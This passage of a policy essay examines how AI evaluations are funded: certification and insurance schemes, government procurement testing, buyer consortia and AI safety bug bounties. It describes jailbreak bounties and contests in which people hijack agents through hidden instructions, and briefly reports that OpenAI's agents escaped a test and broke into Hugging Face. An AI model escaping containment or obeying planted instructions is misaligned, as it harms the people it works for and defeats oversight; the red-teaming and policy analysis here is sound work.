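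The company seeking the certificate chooses the auditor, just as a bond issuer chooses its rater. It now has more than one option, because Sensiba also has provisional accreditation. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business could make auditors less thorough. The company also decides which of its agents to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent".

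Zeltser notes that companies can meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. The section on society covers cyberattacks and threats to national security, so the part of AIUC-1 most like a dangerous capability assessment may rest on the weakest evidence.

A certificate can lead to insurance. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC says that safer systems get better terms, and its cover goes up to $50 million per client. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers losses such as those caused when an agent gives a customer wrong information, but ElevenLabs did not announce the sum insured.

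AIUC writes the standard, helps clients meet it, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this the most serious conflict of interest in the scheme. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. Their loss would depend on whose capital is at risk. The $15 million AIUC raised at launch wouldn't cover a single $50 million claim, and its chief executive, Rune Kvist, says "leading insurers" offer the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses and AIUC earns a commission, AIUC has a reason to certify more clients, though it would still need to keep claims low enough for the insurers to keep backing it.

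### Small policies and broad exclusions

Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees a target with the client, such as an error rate, and pays if the system misses it. CSIS reports that Munich Re itself evaluated one mortgage-screening tool it was insuring. This is close to the ideal arrangement, because the party that would pay for a failure did the testing.

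Most of the sums on offer are small compared with the possible losses.

| Cover | Sum insured |
|---|---|
| Armilla, for errors and poor performance by AI systems | Up to $25 million per client |
| AIUC, for certified agents | Up to $50 million per client |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, reported in October 2025 | Up to about $300 million |

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover, and is paying it from its own funds.

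Meanwhile, many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary business policies. On 1 January 2026 a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI. Not every insurer with permission to use an exclusion will do so. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to.

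Insurers added the exclusions in reaction to risks they had taken on without noticing. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. An insurer that finds such a risk can pay for tests and price the risk, or exclude it at almost no cost. Exclusion is especially tempting because three companies' models account for over 80% of business use. One faulty model could therefore produce thousands of claims at once, and testing clients one by one wouldn't remove that danger.

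Interested parties led or sponsored this research. AIUC employees led the study by Trout and colleagues. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think the study's warnings are overstated. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS paper. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. They may well be right about ordinary business losses.

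### The case for compulsory insurance

In a LawAI essay, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers do the work that the FRONTIER Act gives to IVOs. Developers would choose and pay their insurers, as they would their IVOs, but an insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for the damage.

The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but it wouldn't need to judge whether a model was safe. Insurers would base their prices on the computing power used in training, evaluation results and how a developer released its models. They would charge more for systems that were hard to assess, so developers would have a reason to be open with testers. An insurer could also hire an outside evaluator, which would then have a client that wanted to know about a model's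 problems. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would prompt a new assessment.

Weil would make the insurance compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, when the insurance would mainly protect the victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds this argument weak for the largest developers. Trout estimates that any company can insure commercially for at most about $20 billion, and thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves. The paper lists Anthropic among the smaller startups, but $20 billion was about 1% of Anthropic's market value in November 2026.

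Trout still favours a mandate, for other reasons. Developers are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and each developer has too little reason to worry about the harm its own accident would do to the whole industry. An insurer that covered all of them would have to take that wider harm into account. Trout would therefore limit the mandate to catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one that its customers own). Trout works for AIUC, but AIUC did not fund the article.

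Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a "captive", an insurer that the developer owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives. If a captive hired the evaluators, the developer would in effect be paying for its own tests again.

### How much an insurer would pay to find a dangerous fault

The minimum cover would largely determine how much testing an insurer paid for. Suppose a hidden fault raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.01% to 0.1% (invented probabilities), and the disaster would cause $100 billion of damage. The table shows each party's expected extra yearly loss if nobody finds the fault.

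| Who bears the loss | Most it could lose | Expected extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with OpenAI's reported level of cover | $300 million | $270,000 |
| Insurers at the commercial limit | $20 billion | $18 million |
| Everyone together | $100 billion | $90 million |

At $300 million of cover, an insurer considering only this disaster wouldn't spend $900,000 on a thorough assessment, because finding the fault would be worth only $270,000 a year to it. At $20 billion of cover, the insurers could afford many assessments and a laboratory trial like the one in Boston. A low minimum could therefore attract insurers but lead to little testing.

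Even $20 billion may be too little. LawAI says COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. LawAI concedes that for losses on that scale, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt long before paying all the victims. The essay proposes also requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones. That would help, but it relies on someone else discovering that an assessment is false, which is the weakness of ordinary audits.

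LawAI answers that precautions against small losses also reduce the largest ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better containment would have prevented that incident and would also help in a far worse one. The argument is convincing for containment, security and monitoring, but much weaker for biological weapons, because a model with dangerous knowledge of viruses may never cause a small claim. An insurer concerned with everyday losses would have no reason to test for such knowledge.

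### Prices without a claims record

Insurers have covered new risks that had no claims history. LawAI's examples include satellites, early cyberattacks and nuclear reactors. An insurer can offer cover without knowing the exact risk, as long as it can set a price it is willing to accept, and it can charge more when there is little evidence.

The harder problem is that insurers would not correct a wrong price through experience. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance each year, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. In those years, an insurer that skipped the tests could charge less than a careful rival, take the rival's clients and report higher profits.

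Trout and colleagues propose pricing cover with technical tests instead of claims data, partly because AI changes too quickly for past claims to be much of a guide. This would create demand for evaluators, but premiums would be only as accurate as the tests. Insurers also lack access to models. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, and according to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

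Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that trusted evaluators have to come before insurance, because insurers today have no outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in evaluators coming first. Still, if a law required insurance without giving insurers' testers access to unreleased models, insurers would have to guess at the risks. LawAI hopes that high premiums would persuade developers to grant access. That seems plausible for a small developer, but a very rich one might prefer to pay the higher premium.

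### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. The first significant policies appeared in the late 1990s, and the market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on the security they demanded. Insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By paying clients' ransoms, they arguably helped to finance the criminals.

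Insurers can thus be lenient for much the same reason as auditors hired by developers: a strict one may lose the client. LawAI replies that an insurer that undercharges will lose money on claims. But frequent claims didn't make cyber insurers strict, and the prospect of claims should have even less effect on an insurer of rare catastrophes.

CSIS argues that cyber insurers failed because they never had good ways to inspect their clients' systems, shared too little data on incidents and never agreed on standards. If so, better evaluations could make AI insurance work where cyber insurance didn't, although cyber insurers had two decades to pay for better inspections and mostly chose not to.

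Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, doubt more generally that insurers can replace regulators. People with insurance tend to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting clients and making them pay part of each loss, but Abraham and Schwarcz argue that this mostly limits the damage that insurance itself causes. Suppose an uninsured company has a 2% chance of an accident. Once insured, it becomes careless and the risk rises to 3%, then inspections bring it down to 2.2%. The insurer has cut the risk by more than a quarter, but the risk is still higher than it was without insurance.

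Trout accepts that insurance makes the public safer only if insurers' efforts more than make up for moral hazard. Trout argues that this is most likely where companies were taking too little care to begin with and one insurer covers most of them. A single insurer wouldn't have to relax its standards to keep clients from leaving for a rival. But it would have a great deal of power over developers, and evaluators would depend on one large buyer, as they would under a pooled fund.

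An insurer also has no natural reason to publish its test results. If they show that a model is dangerous, it can raise the price or refuse cover, and the public may never learn why. Weil's disclosure rule therefore matters even where the insurer's incentives are good.

### Ordinary losses and catastrophic misuse

Insurance is most promising for ordinary business losses. Air Canada had to pay a passenger C$812 after its chatbot gave him false information about refunds. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate its executives on video calls. Insurers can afford losses of this size, and such losses should be common enough to show within a few years whether certified agents cause fewer claims. If they don't, the insurers behind AIUC will have a good reason to demand harder tests. A shared institute like the IIHS could then publish ratings that uninsured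 businesses could also use.

The same approach is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse. Trout and colleagues say insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal use of AI. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they often don't cover the worst cases. A court might also decide that a terrorist, not the developer, was responsible for an attack, and the developer's insurer might then owe nothing.

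Several proposals borrow from nuclear power, where American law divides the cost of an accident into layers. A reactor's owner buys private insurance, all reactor owners contribute if the damage exceeds it, and the government backs both layers. CSIS describes an AI version, sketched by Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If seven developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe about $2.9 billion after a rival's disaster.

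That would give every developer a strong reason to want its rivals tested. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that shared liability could lead developers to form a mutual and monitor one another, as many large American law firms have done. The mutual could choose the evaluators for all seven, so that no developer picked its own. But the seven would share an interest in low premiums and keeping alarming findings quiet, so the mutual would need outside directors and a duty to publish.

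Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against disasters too large for any private insurance pool to cover, and charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. Some of the money would pay for safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on the effective computing power used in training. A developer then couldn't lower its fee by finding a lenient evaluator or by making the model safer. A discount for good test results would reward safety, but then someone other than the developer would have to choose the tester.

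## Testing paid for by customers and government buyers

A company that buys an unreliable model bears much of the loss, so it has a reason to want accurate tests, as an insurer does. If it runs the tests or hires someone to run them, the developer has no say in who does the work. More often, though, the buyer asks the seller for a certificate, and the seller chooses and pays the assessor, as in a developer-pays arrangement.

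### Certificates that the seller pays for

Businesses that buy software commonly ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how well the supplier protects its customers' data. The supplier chooses the accountants, pays them and shows the same report to every customer. The examination must cover security, but the supplier can leave out privacy, confidentiality and two other topics.

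Buyers like having the supplier hire accountants to produce a report because it costs the buyers almost nothing. But if a purchasing department checks only that a report exists, the supplier gains nothing by hiring thorough accountants and may prefer quick, cheap ones. Customers who ask for an AIUC-1 certificate also leave the choice of auditor to the supplier.

The US Department of Defense planned to demand certificates on a much larger scale. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is a rule for verifying that contractors protect sensitive government information. According to NASA SEWP, a federal purchasing programme, contractors that need outside certification must hire an approved assessor to check 110 security requirements, and can choose one on an online marketplace. The government does its own testing only at the highest of the three levels, where it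 has the most to lose, and checks 24 further requirements there.

The department can also check the assessors' work. Crowell & Moring's *Cybersecurity Matured* explains that if the department audits a contractor and reaches a different result, the department's result takes precedence and the contractor may face penalties. These audits raise the chance of discovering a lenient assessment.

A shortage of assessors may have protected their independence too. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were about 100 assessors, while experts thought the department needed thousands. About 80,000 companies were expected to need an assessment, or 800 for each assessor. An assessor with that much demand could immediately replace a client it angered, so it would lose almost nothing by being strict. With 2,000 assessors, each would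 have 40 clients on average. The competition would shorten waits and lower fees, but it would also give assessors more reason to keep their clients happy.

On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside assessments were due to become mandatory, the department suspended the requirement (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*), so it never found out how this would work at full scale. It said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Elevate Consult, which sells advice on certification, puts typical assessors' fees at $30,000 to $75,000 and cites a department estimate of at least $105,000 for the whole process. A security specialist quoted by Poireault suspects that too few contractors were ready; in a 2025 survey, only 1% felt fully prepared.

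Contractors now assess themselves, apart from some checks by the government. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the about 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause. The responses came from contractors affected by the scheme, so their support is unsurprising. Assessors who had hired staff for November lost much of their expected work because the buyer changed its plans.

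The complaint about cost would be much weaker for frontier AI. For a contractor with $5 million in revenue, $105,000 is about 2% of a year's sales. A $900,000 assessment would be a trivial expense for OpenAI or Anthropic. However, a buyer that required one would have only about seven developers to choose from, and might drop the requirement if its preferred developer refused.

### What American agencies have to test

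Federal agencies must also test vendors' AI systems themselves, "to the greatest extent practicable", before choosing one, under an order from the White House budget director (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). Contracts must let the agency keep testing after the purchase, for example every three or six months.

An agency that runs its own evaluation has to use data the vendor can't see, so the vendor can't tune its system to the test. The agency can instead let the vendor do the testing, if the agency supervises closely and, where practicable, gets enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. A memorandum can't provide money, so agencies have to pay for tests out of their existing budgets. An agency that is short of staff will probably leave the work to the vendor.

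Agencies must follow stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions about matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety. They must test these systems before use and assess their effects, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. The category depends on how the agency uses the model, so a model that could help a terrorist build a virus isn't high-impact if the agency uses it only to summarise letters.

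In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) added rules against political bias in the language models that agencies buy. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as the system card, and may ask for the results of their own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The rules don't call for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

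System cards often describe such tests, but an agency that relies on a card relies mainly on tests the developer ran. Many agencies also buy through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose depends on how willing the developer is to help.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has given the buyer more power through a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the government may test a language model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes it less truthful.

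A June draft of the clause allowed the government to run these tests unannounced and without revealing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A developer that can't choose the tester or see the questions has little opportunity to influence the result. The clause is broad enough to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, but it allows the government to test without requiring it to, so whether testing happens depends largely on whether anyone pays for it.

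Tests would cost each agency less if agencies shared them. GSA runs a platform called USAi, where government employees can try out models before their agencies decide what to buy. In March 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to develop common test methods for it. Agencies have used USAi for free, but CDO Magazine reports that GSA planned to start recovering its costs in fiscal 2027. Depending on how GSA sets the charges, some agencies might leave the platform and rely on what they hear from others.

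Britain relies more on guidance. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, advises departments to involve purchasing specialists early and to test and monitor AI tools for as long as they use them. The department that buys a tool pays for the testing and monitoring. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't certify products for other departments to buy. Central departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, which could save other departments some work.

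### What companies can find out for themselves

Large companies rarely publish what they spend on testing a model before they adopt it, but the cost of running benchmarks gives a rough idea. A company could compare five agents on a selection of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks for around $4,000. Paying a researcher at METR's assumed rate to spend a month writing tests based on the company's own work, and then running GPT-6 Astra once through long tasks, would cost about $56,000. A bank or an airline can easily afford that, but few customers would pay for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston.

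Buyers have good reason to write their own tests. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the use the evaluator examined, because the same model can be safe for drafting emails and unsafe for screening job applicants. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. These organisations need to know how a model will affect their own staff and customers, but most current evaluation is designed to answer developers' questions.

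A buyer can see how a model behaves in the buyer's own offices, but rarely knows how the developer trained it or what safeguards the developer uses. Even governments have trouble getting this information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide complete and credible answers in time, which hampered later audits. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on them. Kalkar and colleagues would also require developers to share information with the evaluators of finished systems, so that a buyer's tester wouldn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

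### Why no single buyer pays

Testing a model for one customer's particular use is most useful to that customer, while testing it for general weaknesses is useful to every customer. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay for the general tests, a situation economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose a test of a popular model costs $1 million and would save each of 100 buyers $50,000, for example by showing which tasks they shouldn't trust it with. The test is worth $5 million in all, but a buyer that paid for it alone would lose $950,000, so nobody runs it without some way of sharing the cost.

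The buyers could form a consortium. If 25 of them paid $40,000 each, every member would gain a net $10,000. The agreement would have to require all 25 to sign before anyone paid, so that each knew dropping out would cancel the test. But if the consortium published the results, the other 75 buyers would gain $50,000 each without paying, so every company would rather be among the 75. Keeping the results private would solve that problem but leave the public uninformed.

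An evaluator could instead pay for the test with its own money and sell the report by subscription. At $20,000 a copy, it would need 50 subscribers to break even. The table compares these arrangements with a test that a government buys and publishes.

| Who pays for the test | Buyers who see the results | Cost to each payer | Total benefit to buyers, minus the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
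| One buyer, privately | 1 | $1 million | –$950,000 |
| Consortium, privately | 25 | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Subscribers | 50 | $20,000 | $1.5 million |
| Government, with publication | 100 | Spread among taxpayers | $4 million |

Government purchase does best in this example because sharing the results with another reader costs nothing, so withholding them from anyone wastes some of the test's value. But government purchase has this advantage only if the government publishes the results. If officials kept a report on an American model secret, as they reportedly did at CAISI in 2026, the private buyers would gain nothing from it.

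Subscriptions depend on keeping the report from people who haven't paid, and a striking result is likely to leak. Investor-paid rating agencies lost much of their market partly for this reason. Subscribers may also have a stake in the findings, as bond investors do. A company that has already built its customer service on Claude could prefer a report that reassures its board.

A consortium has purchasing power, which ordinary evaluators such as METR lack. If 25 large customers told a developer that they would buy its next model only after their own evaluator had tested it, the developer would have a commercial reason to grant early access. The members would have to wait for the test, though, and a company whose competitors were already using the new model might not want to.

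### Tests that even a consortium wouldn't buy

Sharing the cost of a test works only if buyers want the test. They care about reliability and data security because they directly bear the losses when either fails. They also have a growing interest in whether agents obey instructions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, any company giving an agent access to its network had reason to ask whether the same could happen to it. Buyers may pay for some tests of alignment and containment for this reason.

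Buyers have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent an expected $20 million of harm to society, and each of 100 buyers would suffer 0.01% of that harm (all figures are invented). The test is worth $2,000 to each buyer and $200,000 to all 100 combined. Even a consortium of all the buyers would refuse to pay for it, although its value to society is 20 times its cost.

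A buyer can't protect itself from criminal misuse of AI by choosing a safer model. If a criminal uses one developer's model to plan an attack, a bank that bought from another developer is just as exposed. Some customers might even object to stricter safeguards. A drug company whose scientists ask about toxins every day would lose time if those safeguards made a model refuse legitimate questions.

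Certificates could fill part of this gap, because buyers can easily ask for them. Public pressure might be enough to make a few large customers require a recent dangerous capability assessment from every developer. But the developers would then choose the evaluators, and customers with no direct interest in the result would be unlikely to check whether the test was hard.

### Defence departments as buyers

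A defence department has stronger reasons to pay for these tests, because it must protect the country from biological and cyber attacks and know whether a model will fail during a military operation. The American department is also a large customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for work on its classified networks, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

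The public learns little about what the department tests. Neither of Vought's memoranda is binding for national security systems, though agencies may follow them. Secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But it can also keep a school or hospital that uses the same model from learning about a weakness the government paid to find.

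A military buyer may also welcome abilities that worry most other customers. A cyber command, for example, could see a high score on a hacking test as a reason to buy the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says the department reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to relax its restrictions and allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

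That order shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer by refusing to buy. The government could also refuse to buy models that haven't been independently tested for dangerous capabilities, but its published purchasing rules have focused on other things. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that new instructions to the department's buyers were about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If Congress wanted defence money to pay for tests that also protect the public, it could require the department to report serious findings to the developer and to CAISI, and to publish a summary once the developer had fixed the problem.

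## Payment per flaw found: bug bounties

Customers who commission a test usually pay for the tester's time, but a bug bounty pays only for flaws, so the tester earns money by finding them even when the developer is paying. Illinois and California forbid paying auditors based on the result, and Gujarat's bonus rewarded accurate readings whether they were high or low. But nobody relies on a bounty hunter for a balanced verdict, because bounty hunters don't certify that a model is safe.

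### The terms of a bounty

The developer sets the scope, meaning which flaws in which products it will pay for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, the desktop version of the Codex programming tool. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a single prompt that would get past the model's safeguards on all five biology questions in a set. A safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March excludes jailbreaks and covers flaws such as those that let an outsider hijack a user's agent, provided the hijacking works at least half the time.

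The size of the reward influences which flaws people look for. Quinn reports that OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500. Its security bounty, for ordinary software flaws, pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional finding and up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Someone who can find both kinds of flaw could earn far more from the security bounty.

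Usually the developer also judges the claims. OpenAI's own teams assess reports to its safety bounty. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it takes reports of them through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Anthropic designed the scale for telling governments and others about risks, not for setting rewards. If payments did follow the scale, one rule would protect finders, because Anthropic can raise a grade above the calculated score but can't lower it. But the scale would also penalise discretion, because a technique scores higher if it is already public than if a trusted finder has kept it confidential.

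For the most dangerous subjects, developers choose who may take part. OpenAI (2025) vetted applicants for an earlier biology bounty and required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications secret. Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak would help criminals. But these rules also prevent participants from telling the public if OpenAI wrongly rejects their claims.

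Participants also need legal protection, because anti-hacking laws can threaten honest researchers. *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* describes how companies have used standard contracts to set their own rules for this research. For example, Gray Swan, the firm that attacks models' safeguards, promises not to take legal action against people who report flaws in its products in good faith and follow its policy. Under such a promise, a program with a narrow scope limits both what the company pays for and what outsiders can safely examine.

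### What AI bounties have paid

The first AI safety bounties were small. OpenAI's early bounty trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for prizes totaling $20,000 in credit for using its models, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got adequate answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because payments rose with the number of questions answered.

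Anthropic then held a week-long public challenge in February 2025. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company added two prizes on the third day: $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants or teams passed every level. Anthropic paid a further $25,000 in total to the two that had not won an advertised prize.

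Gray Swan ran a much larger contest that spring, with Britain's AI Security Institute as the main sponsor and several developers as co-sponsors. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing confidential data. Gray Swan (2025) reported that they made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times.

| | Anthropic's invited testers | Anthropic's public challenge | Gray Swan's contest |
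|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week | One month |
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Thousands |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | – |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | $171,800 |
| Average pay per hour | $20 | $15 | – |

The invited testers' total hours are uncertain, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, which puts their average pay between $13 and $29 an hour. Even $29 an hour is only about a fifth of the $150 that METR assumes for skilled work.

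Gray Swan paid about $2.77 per successful attempt. The ten highest-ranked people received $53,700, nearly a third of the money, while the other 151 winners averaged about $780. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists $45,000 to be shared among all successes and $300 for the first person to make a given model fail in every way targeted that week. The top ten were also offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which may have been worth more to some of them than the cash.

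Prizes have risen since then. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025) and later $35,000 (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its biology prize to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

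In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents through hidden instructions. The sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Reflection AI also entered its own model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In an earlier contest of this kind, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks, and at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

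### When a bounty is worth a tester's time

A participant's expected gain is the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the value of the hours spent:

expected gain = *p* × prize − hours × outside wage.

Suppose an expert who could earn $150 an hour elsewhere has a 30% chance of winning a $25,000 prize after 100 hours' work. The expected prize is $7,500, but the expert could earn $15,000 elsewhere in that time. A student who values an hour at $10 and has a 5% chance of winning after the same 100 hours can expect $1,250 for time worth $1,000. The prize therefore attracts the student but not the expert, who is six times as likely to find the flaw.

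Doubling the prize to $50,000 lets the expert break even, but only if no one else is competing for it. The next table assumes that several equally good experts each work 100 hours, each has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw that qualifies for the prize, and only the first to report one gets paid.

| Experts competing | Chance that each wins | Expected gain with a $50,000 prize | Prize needed to break even |
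|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $0 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 25.5% | –$2,250 | $59,000 |
| 5 | 16.6% | –$6,700 | $90,000 |
| 10 | 9.7% | –$10,100 | $154,000 |

Competition benefits the developer. If ten experts take part, the chance that at least one finds a flaw is 97%, and the developer pays at most $50,000 for work worth $150,000. But experts who can do this calculation will stay away unless they also want the reputation, enjoy the puzzle or hope for a job.

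Once an expert has found a flaw, the hours are already spent, and the choice is whether to report it or sell it to someone else. Suppose the expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer will accept a claim for $25,000. The report is then worth $20,000 on average, so an offer of $60,000 from a criminal or a spy agency would tempt someone without scruples. To reduce this temptation, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) recommends making payment quicker and more certain. Higher prizes alone may not be enough, because research described in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* found that price is only one of many influences on the market for undisclosed flaws.

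Honest finders may also stay silent. Those who want to publish can't do so under an agreement like OpenAI's, and those who expect a bigger prize next year may wait. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it reduced the reason to wait by applying the new rates to pending reports and to awards from the previous 30 days. Competition also discourages waiting, since someone else may claim the prize first.

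### What brings in more reports

Google's security bounty provides good evidence on the effect of raising rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of findings marked as exceptional quality tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. The number of flaws rated high or critical in severity rose by only 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled.

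The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws while using Google's products and report them for reasons other than money. Professionals respond more to the size of the reward and find more of the important flaws. All of the researchers worked at Google. Something else could have changed in the same months, but two Google bounties with unchanged rewards showed no similar rise. An earlier thesis, *Hacking for Good*, also found that typical participants respond weakly to higher rewards, with a 10% increase bringing only 1% to 2% more reports.

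New bounties attract the most attention. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 bounties on HackerOne and found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined. By their formula, the weekly rate in week 16 would be about a third of the rate in week one. Later flaws earned higher rewards, but not enough to make up for being harder to find, so people moved on to newer bounties. Frontier developers release models often, and each release could serve as a new launch.

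Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit new people rather than work harder to keep those who have already done well. OpenAI's security bounty instead pays larger bonuses to participants who reach higher loyalty tiers. Google's results partly support OpenAI's approach, because experienced participants found many of the additional high-value flaws. A bounty probably needs both groups, since veterans know the product and newcomers try things veterans haven't thought of.

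AI can now write reports at almost no cost, which makes open bounties harder to run. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its open-source bounty in 2026, and Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, says technology companies are struggling to pick out the real flaws. Suppose a false report costs $2 to produce and has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000. The sender gains $3 on average, but if each report takes $100 of staff time to check, the company spends $100,000 on checking for every $5,000 it pays out.

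Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Invitation-only bounties keep out most bad reports, but they also exclude talented unknowns like the Melbourne lawyer who performed best in Gray Swan's original arena.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

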